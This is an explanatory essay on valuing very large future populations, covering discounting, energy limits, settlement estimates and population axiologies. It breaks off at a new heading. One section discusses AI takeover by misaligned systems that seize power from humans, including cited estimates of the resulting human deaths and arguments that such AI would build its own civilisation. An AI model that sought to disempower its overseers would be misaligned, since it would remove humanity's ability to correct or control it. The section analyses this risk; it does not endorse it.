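# How to value very large future populations and resources, with and without discounting

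## What does it mean to put a value on a very large future?

Putting a value on a future means judging how good or bad it would be, counting everyone who lives in it, so that it can be compared with other futures. Economists do this on a small scale when they weigh a flood barrier's cost today against the damage it prevents in fifty years. Philosophers have extended this to the whole future of humanity. The work draws on population ethics (the study of how the number of people affects value), welfare economics (the study of how to add up gains and losses across people and dates) and longtermism (a moral view that gives great weight to the very long run). All three require a way to compare futures that differ enormously in length and population.

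### Value and obligation

A judgement about value does not settle what anyone ought to do. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue for strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of present actions is their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper explains that they defend both an axiological version, about how good our actions are, and a deontic version, about what we should do.

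Moving from a claim about the future's value to a claim about what people ought to do requires an extra premise. One candidate is the Stakes Principle. Ordinary morality includes constraints, such as not killing one person to save five, and prerogatives, such as a parent's freedom to put their own child first. According to the Stakes Principle, these become insignificant when enough value is at stake, so people ought simply to do whatever is best. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds to reject it. Someone who agrees can accept every figure in a calculation of future value and still deny that they are obliged to give up their savings for the far future.

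People who calculate the value of the future often accept that such calculations cover only part of morality. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats good consequences as one consideration to weigh against others, such as special obligations to people alive now. In "Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Ord offers a method for measuring how much value is at stake and leaves personal freedoms and unbreakable rules to the rest of moral theory.

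### The basic sum

Ord draws humanity's history as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment as the height. The area under the curve is the total value, which equals the average height times the length. A future that lasts a thousand times as long, at the same average height, is therefore a thousand times as good.

What sets the height depends on one's theory of value. The simplest answer comes from the total view. This is a population axiology, meaning a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and on it the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The height in any year is then the number of people alive times their average welfare. With a weight for time and a probability for each possible future, the sum becomes:

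$$\text{value} = \sum_{i} p_i \sum_{t} D_t \times N_{i,t} \times w_{i,t}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future $i$, $D_t$ is the weight on year $t$, $N_{i,t}$ is the number of people in that future and year, and $w_{i,t}$ is their average welfare.

Suppose a settlement of 100 people has two possible futures. With probability 0.75 it lasts three years and grows. With probability 0.25 a storm wipes it out at the end of the first year. Welfare runs on a scale where 0 marks a year that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and 10 marks an excellent one. If the storm misses, the figures are:

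| Year | People | Average welfare | People × welfare | Discount factor | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 0.64 | 768 |
| Total | | | 2,700 | | 2,068 |

The discount factor is the weight given to something at a later date, and the discount rate is how fast that weight falls each year. In the table, the weight falls by a fifth each year. Economists usually write the factor as $1/(1+r)^t$, which makes the table's rate 25%. Rates used in practice are much lower, but they compound, so at 2% a year the factor after a century is about 0.14.

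If the storm hits, the settlement's value is only the 500 from its first year. The expected value is the average over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability: 0.75 × 2,068 + 0.25 × 500 = 1,676. The settlement's actual value will be either 2,068 or 500, so the expected value is not a forecast. Welfare can also be negative. If the 200 people in year 2 had an average welfare of −6, they would subtract 768 from the total, and a larger population with that average would subtract more.

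A discount rate can represent three different things. The first is growing wealth, which matters because an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of someone who is already rich (the Ramsey rule expresses this as a formula). The second is the risk that the future never comes. The third is pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later.

Which of these belongs in $D_t$ depends on what the rest of the sum already contains. The sum adds up welfare, not money, so growing wealth gives no reason to shrink its later terms. The probabilities already include the risk of the storm, so including it in the discount factor too would count it twice. Ord also has a practical reason to keep risk in the probabilities, since a fixed yearly discount cannot represent a danger that rises and falls over time, or one that people can reduce. That leaves pure time preference, which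 Ord sets at zero.

Even without discounting, the risk of extinction can greatly reduce the expected value of the future. The simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of preventing human extinction, gives every century of human life the same value and the same extinction hazard $r$, the chance that humanity dies out in that century. The chance of surviving the next $n$ centuries is $(1-r)^n$, and adding these chances over all future centuries gives $(1-r)/r$. The whole future is therefore worth four centuries of human life if the hazard is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

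This framework assumes that value can be added up, at least roughly, and that each part of it can be assigned to a date. Ord points out that the second assumption excludes some theories, such as the view that what matters is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, the value of an extra life next year depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The framework does fit theories on which additional people at any one time add less and less value. It also fits some person-affecting views, which value the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway, but not the creation of extra people.

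### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument that the size of the future matters comes from the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit supposes that most people see a larger gap between the first and second outcomes, but he thinks the gap between the second and third is very much greater.

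In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills another 80 million. If only those deaths counted, the first gap would be 99 times the second. But the total war also prevents the lives of everyone who would have descended from the survivors. If each life counts equally, the second gap is larger once those later lives number more than 7.84 billion. A civilisation that recovered would exceed that number within a few generations.

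So the ranking holds even if the future is far shorter than the billion years for which Parfit expects the Earth to stay habitable. It still holds with a 20% extinction hazard per century, which leaves an expected four centuries after recovery. At some 10 billion lives per century, that is 40 billion lives, about five times the break-even figure. The billion years support Parfit's stronger claim that the difference is "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit notes that if its possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed.

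Parfit expects both classical utilitarians and people who agree with them on little else to think extinction far worse. For classical utilitarians, the reason is the lost happiness. The others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They should agree about extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in later centuries.

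One could reject Parfit's ranking by taking a person-affecting view, on which the unborn descendants may add nothing to the loss, or by discounting later welfare steeply enough to shrink the loss. The survivors of the 99% war also might never rebuild. The first gap would then contain most of the lost future as well as most of the deaths, and the ranking could reverse even for someone who counts every future life in full.

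### Extinction, survival and control

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently removes most of it. "Humanity" here includes any descendant species. A war that kills everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a war whose survivors never rebuild. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

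Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, concludes that humanity's potential should be measured by expected value, so an existential catastrophe removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The exact fraction is somewhat arbitrary, and Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be reasonable. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. If potential meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship would not reduce it, which seems wrong.

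Human control is the continuing ability of humans to decide how to use the future's resources and to change course. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls the loss of such influence disenfranchisement, and distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people can no longer feed and house themselves or build good lives. A population could live comfortably and still have no say in where civilisation goes. Human control doesn't require democracy, since humans would still be in control if a single human dictator decided everything.

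AI takeover is the permanent loss of human control to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. Bales limits the term to cases where AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside the possibility that the world slowly becomes too complex for people to steer. Humans can lose control either way. Politicians have begun to treat this as a practical matter. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to support the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

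An AI takeover need not cause human extinction, though any survivors would have lost control. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rough guess that a takeover by misaligned AI systems (ones acting egregiously against their developers' intentions) would cause literal human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of living people in expectation. It argues that rapid industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, but that sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even slight concern for humans might be enough. This is speculative and depends heavily on the chance of such concern, which Redwood Research puts at perhaps 85% and a reader commenting on the notes puts at no more than 10–15%.

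The three outcomes affect the basic sum differently. Extinction sets the number of humans to zero from that date on. If humanity survives without control, people still exist, but their welfare and the use of nearly everything else depend on what AI systems do. If humanity survives with control, both depend on human choices, which could be poor. MacAskill suspects that if humanity avoided catastrophe, it would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one about as good as humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well.

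Non-human beings complicate this further, because their welfare may belong in the sum too. MacAskill's introduction to *Better Futures* groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction as a future of roughly zero value. But a later essay in the same series, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), argues that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, so whether takeover is bad in the long run depends on how good that civilisation would be. Greaves allows that even human extinction caused by AI systems that feel nothing need not be an existential catastrophe, if those systems went on to create many other beings with high welfare. The definitions therefore leave open whether AI takeover is an existential catastrophe, and answering that question requires argument and evidence.

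Anyone who wants a figure for a very large future has to make at least five choices:

- **Size.** How many people could there be, for how long, and with how much energy and material to use?
- **The weight of numbers.** Do twice as many good lives, or twice the resources equally well used, make a future twice as good?
- **The weight of time.** Does welfare count for less because it comes later, and if so, how quickly does its weight fall?
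- **The weight of small chances.** Should a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast future count for a full billionth of its value?
- **Who decides.** Will humans or AI systems choose how to use the resources, and how much better or worse would the results be?

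## How many people and how much energy could the future contain?

Everyone needs energy, at least for food and warmth, so the energy a civilisation can collect limits how many people it can support. Nobody can forecast population over thousands of years, but physicists know fairly well how much energy the Sun and other stars give off. Most estimates of how large the future could be therefore start from energy capture, the rate at which a civilisation takes in and uses energy, measured in watts.

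*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's energy capture at about 12 trillion watts, or 1,500 watts for each of 8 billion people. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly 17,000 times what humanity captures. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion.

The Kardashev scale, which the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised, ranks civilisations by energy capture. It originally had three levels, for a planet, a star and a galaxy. Ord adds one at each end:

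| Level | What the civilisation captures | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| K0 | As much as the first civilisation, in ancient Mesopotamia | 10⁸ |
| K1 | All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| K2 | The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| K3 | The light of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| K4 | The light of every galaxy humanity could ever affect | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |

The scale is logarithmic, and Ord places humanity at about K0.55. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the Sun's total output in under 1,600 years. Growth at a fixed percentage could not last much longer than that, because a civilisation would need new stars faster than it could travel to them. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this the Asimov Limit. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, but *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) cites a calculation that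 a settled region growing by 2% a year would reach the limit at a radius of about 160 light years.

### An Earth-bound future and a solar future

The number of people a civilisation can support at once is its energy capture divided by the energy each person uses. Multiplying by the number of lifetimes that fit into its history gives the total number of lives:

$$\text{lives} = \frac{P}{p} \times \frac{T}{L}$$

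Here $P$ is energy capture, $p$ is the power each person uses, $T$ is how long the civilisation lasts and $L$ is the length of a life.

Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That period spans 12,500 successive lifetimes, so 1.25 × 10¹⁴ people would live in total. Energy would hardly limit this population, because even if everyone used 10,000 watts, nearly seven times today's average, together they would need only a two-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the planet.

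If people built collectors in space and captured 1% of the Sun's output, they would have 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts. At 10,000 watts each, that would support 3.8 × 10²⁰ people at a time, or about 5 × 10²⁴ lives over a million years. That is 38 billion times as many lives as in the Earth-bound future, over the same period and using only one star. Materials could run short before energy does. The Earth's entire mass would provide about 16 tonnes per person for housing, soil and machinery.

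A million years is a guess, but some evidence supports it. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also assumes that an Earth-bound humanity lasts a million years, partly because mammal species typically last one to ten million. At 11 billion lives a century, Newberry gets at least 100 trillion lives, close to the total above.

That evidence covers only natural risks. Humanity could expect to last another million years only if the total risk of extinction stayed at about 0.01% a century. The estimates Newberry collects for this century mostly fall between 1% and 20%. If the risk stayed at 20%, humanity's expected future on Earth would be four centuries, or about 50 billion lives. Newberry replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. A catastrophe can take away at most the million years, but if humanity learned to protect itself, it might last until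 the Earth became uninhabitable, in about a billion years. A 1% chance of lasting that long adds ten million years to the expected total. I find the arithmetic persuasive, but humanity could last that long only if the risk fell and stayed low.

The total number of future lives rises quickly the longer humanity lasts. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) discusses an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The expected loss from that risk is up to 10⁵ lives if we count only people alive now, and very roughly 10¹³ by Kent's estimate if we also count future people. The larger figure implies about 5 × 10¹⁷ future lives, which a population of ten billion would reach in four billion years.

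### How much of the universe could people reach?

The universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and if it keeps accelerating, even light that leaves today will never reach most of them. Ord calculates that this light could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. He calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and it holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe.

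Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could, or about 20 million galaxies. It would have to keep regaining speed to get that far, because the expansion of the universe slows anything that coasts. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) finds that an object coasting from a tenth of light speed can cross about 850 million light years. That is roughly half as far as a craft that keeps regaining speed, which cuts the reachable volume to about a seventh.

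A civilisation's lifespan also limits how far it can spread. A craft at a tenth of light speed covers 100,000 light years in a million years, so a civilisation that lasted only that long could spread across the Milky Way but not far beyond it. Delaying expansion would reduce its reach much less. Ord estimates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or about 0.02% over a million years.

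All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) reports that recent data disfavour this assumption at roughly 3–4 standard deviations, compared with a model in which the density changes. If dark energy eventually became negative, the universe would stop expanding and collapse. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits one such model to the data and gets a collapse in about 20 billion years. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) lists two other possibilities. Dark energy could strengthen again and tear everything apart, or the universe could neither collapse nor be torn apart.

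The data may also be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe with unevenly spread matter that constant dark energy describes well on average. One of their 20 simulated observers still inferred changing dark energy consistent with the real measurements. A collapse in 20 billion years would not affect the solar future, but it would rule out estimates that rely on trillions of years.

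Humanity might also have to share the universe with other civilisations. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilisations that expand quickly and stop when they meet each other. They estimate that each ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than a six-hundredth of the affectable universe. They also estimate that humanity's descendants could meet another such civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

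Their model relies on alien civilisations, which nobody has observed. David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) examines how rare expanding civilisations must be, given that none has reached us. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Kipping calculates that if self-replicating probes travelled at a tenth of light speed, one launch per 24 quadrillion stars would have filled half the universe by now. An infrared survey described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) found no galaxies obviously dominated by energy-harvesting civilisations.

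We may see no other civilisations because they almost never arise, in which case humanity may have a vast region to itself. But if they arise and don't expand, whatever stops them could stop humanity too. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) offers a mundane reason they might not expand: reaching the nearest stars may be possible, but the benefits might not outweigh the costs and risks.

If humans went extinct, any expanding aliens would fill at least part of humanity's possible share of the universe. Overcoming Bias' *What Is At Stake?* argues that the universe will be full of advanced creatures in any case. On this view, humanity controls its descendants' experiences for roughly the next billion years and can influence the mix of cultures after that.

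### Bostrom's and Newberry's estimates

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He assumed that the supercluster contains 10¹³ stars and that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, each star could support 10²⁵ digital minds at once, and the whole supercluster could support 10³⁸.

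With lives of a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. Dividing by the three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For biological people only, Bostrom assumed 10 billion around each star, which gives a loss of over 10¹³ lives per second. (Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed.)

The loss per second depends on starlight being the scarce resource. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass. If a civilisation could harness that energy, the starlight it missed before arriving would hardly matter.

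Newberry asks how many lives to expect, which requires a probability for each possible future as well as its size. The report gives these approximate totals:

| Limit of settlement | Biological lives | Lives if digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| Affectable universe | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The Solar System total comes from about 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century for 2.5 billion years. Newberry scales up the Earth's population by the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight reaching the Earth, which allows each person about 17 million watts. The solar future above allows much less power per person, so it supports more people on 1% of the Sun's output than Newberry's estimate does on all of it.

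On Newberry's own assumptions, the biological totals for the galaxy and beyond appear to be around 100,000 times too low because of an arithmetical error. Newberry multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the Milky Way and gets 10²⁵ lives per century, but with 10¹¹ stars the answer should be about 2 × 10³⁰.

Newberry's main estimate is about 10³⁰ expected lives. The report lists only a sceptic's probabilities and links to a model where readers can enter their own. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the table, because even a 1% chance of settling the Milky Way with biological people would add 10³⁴ expected lives. That chance would have to be around one in a million to keep the total near 10³⁰, yet Newberry argues that ruling out such settlement would be overconfident.

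The sceptic gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, gives anything larger no chance, and expects a trillionth of resources to go to digital minds. Newberry reports that this leaves about 10²⁸ expected lives, but the listed inputs give about 10²³, since a ten-thousandth of 10²⁷ is 10²³ and the digital minds add only a thousandth more. That is still a billion times the Earth-bound total. The Solar System would contribute less than the Earth only if its probability were below one in 10 trillion. These expected values give small chances their full weight, which may or may not be justified.

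### Which inputs matter most?

The Sun's output is a measurement. The share of it that people could capture, the power each person would need and the length of time they would survive are all guesses. Changing one guess at a time alters the solar future's 5 × 10²⁴ lives as follows:

| Input | Solar future | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sunlight captured | 1% | One millionth: ÷ 10,000 | All of it: × 100 |
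| Power per person | 10,000 watts | 180,000 watts: ÷ 18 | 20 watts: × 500 |
| Duration | 1 million years | 400 years: ÷ 2,500 | 5 billion years: × 5,000 |
| Stars settled | 1 | – | Milky Way: × 10¹¹ |

The 20 watts is roughly what a human brain uses, and Newberry assumes that a digital mind could run on the same. Bostrom's figures imply about 38 watts per mind around a star like the Sun. Present-day hardware would need far more. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that an AI model uses about 1.8 joules to produce one token, a fragment of a word, and that this takes around 10¹² operations. At that efficiency, a digital mind running at Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations per second would need about 180,000 watts, 18 times as much as a biological person in the solar future.

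Computers could become far more energy-efficient. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that current systems use at least 10¹⁹ times the theoretical minimum energy per token at room temperature. Ord notes that this minimum falls as the universe cools, so a civilisation that waited 500 billion years might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, if it could build computers that worked at such low temperatures. Other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting. Nobody knows how much of this improvement is achievable, how much computation a mind needs, or whether digital minds would have welfare at all.

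Humanity might also go extinct before it can use much of the Sun's output. At 2% growth a year, energy use would take about 1,300 years to reach 1% of that output. If the risk of extinction were 20% per century, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting that long. Settlements far apart could later lower the risk, since a disaster in one might not reach the others, but people would have to survive long enough to build them.

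### Falling birth rates

The future could also contain few people even without a catastrophe. *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) projects the world's population if the number of young children per adult of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5% every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. The population would drop from 8.1 billion to 2.8 billion by 2124 and 360 million by 2174, and humans would be extinct by 2394.

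That future contains very few lives. The world has roughly 660 million children under five. If each later five-year group were 7.5% smaller than the one before, all future births would total about 8 billion. The true total would probably be lower because the number of adults would shrink. The Earth-bound future contains over 15,000 times as many lives.

A five-year trend is a weak basis for a forecast spanning nearly four centuries, but extinction doesn't require the decline to continue. The United Nations' main projection is for about 10.3 billion people in 2100, with an average of 1.84 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace a generation. If fertility stayed at 1.84 for ever, each generation would be about 12% smaller than the last. All the generations together would then be only about eight times the size of the first, or tens of billions of lives, which is far short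 of 10¹⁴.

The Earth-bound future therefore requires fertility to return to replacement level and stay there on average. Swanson and Tayman consider a recovery implausible. However, fertility could differ widely between groups. If one group kept its fertility above replacement and passed its habits on to its children, it would eventually make up most of the population, and total numbers would rise again. A projection that applies one falling rate to the whole world cannot show this.

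The solar future would require much more than each generation replacing itself, since its population is 38 billion times larger than that of the Earth-bound future. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* notes that if population growth falls to zero, population pressure no longer drives expansion into space. People would need another reason to go, or a way to create new people that doesn't depend on birth rates, such as copying digital minds.

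## Does adding more good lives make the future better?

The solar future described above contains 38 billion times as many lives as the Earth-bound one. It could be 38 billion times as good, barely better, or no better at all, depending on the population axiology. Philosophers usually compare these theories by counting whole lives rather than years, so in this section a welfare of 0 means a whole life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

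### Five views and two worlds

Suppose World X contains 10 billion people with an excellent welfare of 80 each. World Y contains 10²⁰ people with a welfare of 1 each, so their lives are barely worth living. Greaves's *Population axiology* states the main theories as formulas, most of which depend only on the number of people who ever live (N) and their average welfare (Q).

On the total view, a population's value is N × Q, where N is the number of people and Q is their average welfare. On the average view, it is Q. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra person improves the world only if their welfare is above that level. A variable-value view multiplies Q by a function g(N), which is nearly proportional to N when N is small and levels off towards a ceiling as N grows. For example, g(N) = N × 10¹¹ / (N + 10¹¹) has a ceiling of 10¹¹.

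Different person-affecting views use different formulas. One adds up the welfare of only the people who exist in both outcomes, so its result depends on who exists in each.

| View | Formula | World X | World Y | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ | Y |
| Average | Q | 80 | 1 | X |
| Critical level of 2 | N × (Q − 2) | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | −10²⁰ | X |
| Variable value | Q × g(N) | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | X |
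| Person-affecting, if nobody lives in both worlds | Welfare of people in both | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Person-affecting, if everyone in X also lives in Y | Welfare of people in both | 8 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | X |

On the total view, Y is 125 million times as good as X. The critical-level result depends on where the level is set. If it were 0.5 instead of 2, Y would score 5 × 10¹⁹, far more than X.

### A vast future against a modest one

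X and Y differ in quality as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, suppose every life in both the Earth-bound and the solar future has a welfare of 50. On the total view, the solar future is 38 billion times as good. The same is true on a critical-level view if the level is well below 50. If the level were 60, every extra life would make things worse, and the solar future would be 38 billion times as bad.

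On the average view, the two futures are equally good. On the variable-value view in the table, the Earth-bound future already reaches 99.9% of the ceiling, so the solar future is less than a thousandth better. With a ceiling of 10³⁰, the solar future would again be about 38 billion times as good, and nothing in the theory determines how high the ceiling should be. On the person-affecting view in the table, the people created in either future add nothing to its value.

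The average view can still give a strong reason to prevent extinction. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that later generations will probably have better lives, which would raise the average across all of history. If 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 10, the Earth-bound future would raise the average to 49.97 and the solar future would raise it to 50. With these figures, survival greatly raises the average, but the size of the future makes little difference to it.

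That changes if many other beings exist whom our choices don't affect, such as distant aliens. If there are M of them with an average welfare of b, adding n people with a welfare of w raises the overall average by:

$$\frac{n(w-b)}{M+n}$$

When M is much larger than n, this gain grows in proportion to n, as it would on a critical-level view with b as the critical level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that a wide range of theories behave this way when the background population is large enough. If there were 10³⁰ background lives averaging less than 50, then even on the average view, adding the solar future would be about 38 billion times as valuable as adding the Earth-bound one. But nobody knows whether so many other beings exist.

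A large background population also makes the average view much less appealing. If the 10³⁰ background lives had an average welfare of 0, adding Y would raise the average 125 million times as much as adding X would. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* calls this Repugnant Addition. If the background average were −10, adding 10²⁰ people with a welfare of −5 would also be better, on the average view, than adding X.

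Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to each outcome, weighting each view by how likely it seems. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours whatever is best on the total and critical-level views, even for someone who finds those views unlikely. However, the method requires a common unit of value across theories, and an improbable theory can determine the choice because it assigns the largest values.

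### The repugnant conclusion

The claim that Y is better than X is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In Parfit's version, for any population of at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives, a large enough population would be better, even if every life in it were barely worth living.

The total view also has a harsher implication, known as the very repugnant conclusion. Adding 10¹⁵ suffering people, each with a welfare of −100, to World Y subtracts 10¹⁷ from the total. That is only a thousandth of Y's value, so the resulting world is still far better than X on the total view.

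*Population Ethics* lists three reasons to distrust the intuition that X is better than Y. People grasp very large numbers poorly. They may picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, although by definition it is good for the person living it. They may also imagine themselves as one of the inhabitants, and anyone would rather live in X. These points weaken the intuition, but they don't show that Y is better.

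Parfit's mere addition paradox is a more serious challenge, because it leads to Y without assuming the total view. If we add 90 billion people with a welfare of 45 to X and leave the original 10 billion at 80, nobody is worse off and the new people have good lives, so the world seems no worse than before. If all 100 billion people had a welfare of 52 instead, the total and the average (previously 48.5) would both rise and the inequality would disappear, which seems like an improvement. The new world therefore seems better than X. Ten rounds in the same proportions produce 10²⁰ people with a welfare of about 1.1, almost exactly World Y.

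Anyone who thinks X is better than Y must reject one of the steps, or deny that a series of improvements always adds up to an improvement.

### Why every theory has a cost

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no population axiology can satisfy certain sets of plausible principles. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains that in such proofs the principles together produce a cycle of outcomes, each of which must be better than the next, and no ranking can contain a cycle.

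One could reject the first step of the paradox, which adds people with good lives without making anyone else worse off. The average view rejects it because the new people lower the average. But this view also implies what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Adding a billion people with a welfare of −10 to World X lowers the average to 71.8. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 60 lowers it to 70, so on the average view it would be better to add the billion people with bad lives.

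Critical-level views have the same problem. With a critical level of 2, adding one person with a welfare of −100 subtracts 102 from the total, and adding 103 people with a welfare of 1 subtracts 103, so creating the one terrible life would be better. With a level of 20, creating that life would even be better than creating 13 people with a welfare of 10. A lower level avoids the worst of these cases, but then an enormous population just above the level can outweigh any number of excellent lives.

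A critical-range view replaces the single level with a range. Adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. But if the range runs from 0 to 2, X and Y can't be ranked, so the view won't satisfy someone who is sure that X is better.

One could instead reject the step that makes everyone equal. Greaves describes a theory from the philosopher Theodore Sider that gives full weight to the best-off person and progressively less to each person below them. Under this theory, adding a good life always makes the world better, yet no number of barely good lives can beat World X. Sider offered the theory only to show that these two results are logically compatible. However, it implies that moving two people from welfare levels of 100 and 20 to 65 each can make the world worse,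 even though their total welfare rises.

The total view satisfies every other principle in these theorems, so accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way to resolve them all. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agree that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. The 29 signatories have different reasons, and they don't all think the conclusion is true. Some, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö, had already defended it in print. The statement is good evidence that many specialists no longer reject a theory just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't show that they accept the total view.

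### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people reject the idea that creating a happy person makes the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

This neutrality is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Suppose adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world with an extra person at wellbeing level 5 is as good as the original, and so is a world with the same person at level 100. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

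Counting only people who exist in both outcomes avoids that contradiction, but it works poorly for the far future, where different choices lead to different people being born. If nobody lives in both X and Y, each outcome scores 0, even if everyone in Y is in agony.

Many supporters of person-affecting views therefore adopt the procreative asymmetry, the principle that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but creating a happy person doesn't make it better. This fits the common view that couples have a reason not to conceive a child they expect to suffer terribly, but no duty to conceive one they expect to be happy.

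The asymmetry can make a vast future worse than none. Suppose one life in a billion is miserable and the rest are excellent. The Earth-bound future would contain 125,000 miserable lives, and the solar future about 5 × 10¹⁵. If the excellent lives add no value, an empty universe would be better than either future, and the solar future would be 38 billion times as bad as the Earth-bound one. *Population Ethics* presents this kind of result as a strong reason to reject the simple asymmetry. Under a weaker version, worlds with good lives and empty worlds cannot be ranked against each other, so a flourishing civilisation is still no better than an empty world.

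Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering. On strict negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, including the suffering within happy lives, so any realistic future is worse than an empty one. More moderate views also count happiness but give suffering more weight. If a miserable life counts *k* times as much as an equally intense happy one, a future is bad overall when the share of miserable lives exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That share is 25% if *k* is 3, and about 0.1% if *k* is 1,000. On these moderate views, a larger population with the same mix of lives makes a good future better and a bad future worse.

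Problems also arise if the value of good lives has a ceiling but the badness of miserable lives doesn't. Take the variable-value function above, and suppose that good lives have a welfare of 50 and one life in a million has a welfare of −50. The good lives can never be worth more than 5 × 10¹² in total. The miserable lives subtract only about 6 × 10⁹ in the Earth-bound future, but about 2 × 10²⁰ in the solar future. Growth therefore makes the future terrible, even if the proportion of people who suffer stays the same.

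### Does variety matter?

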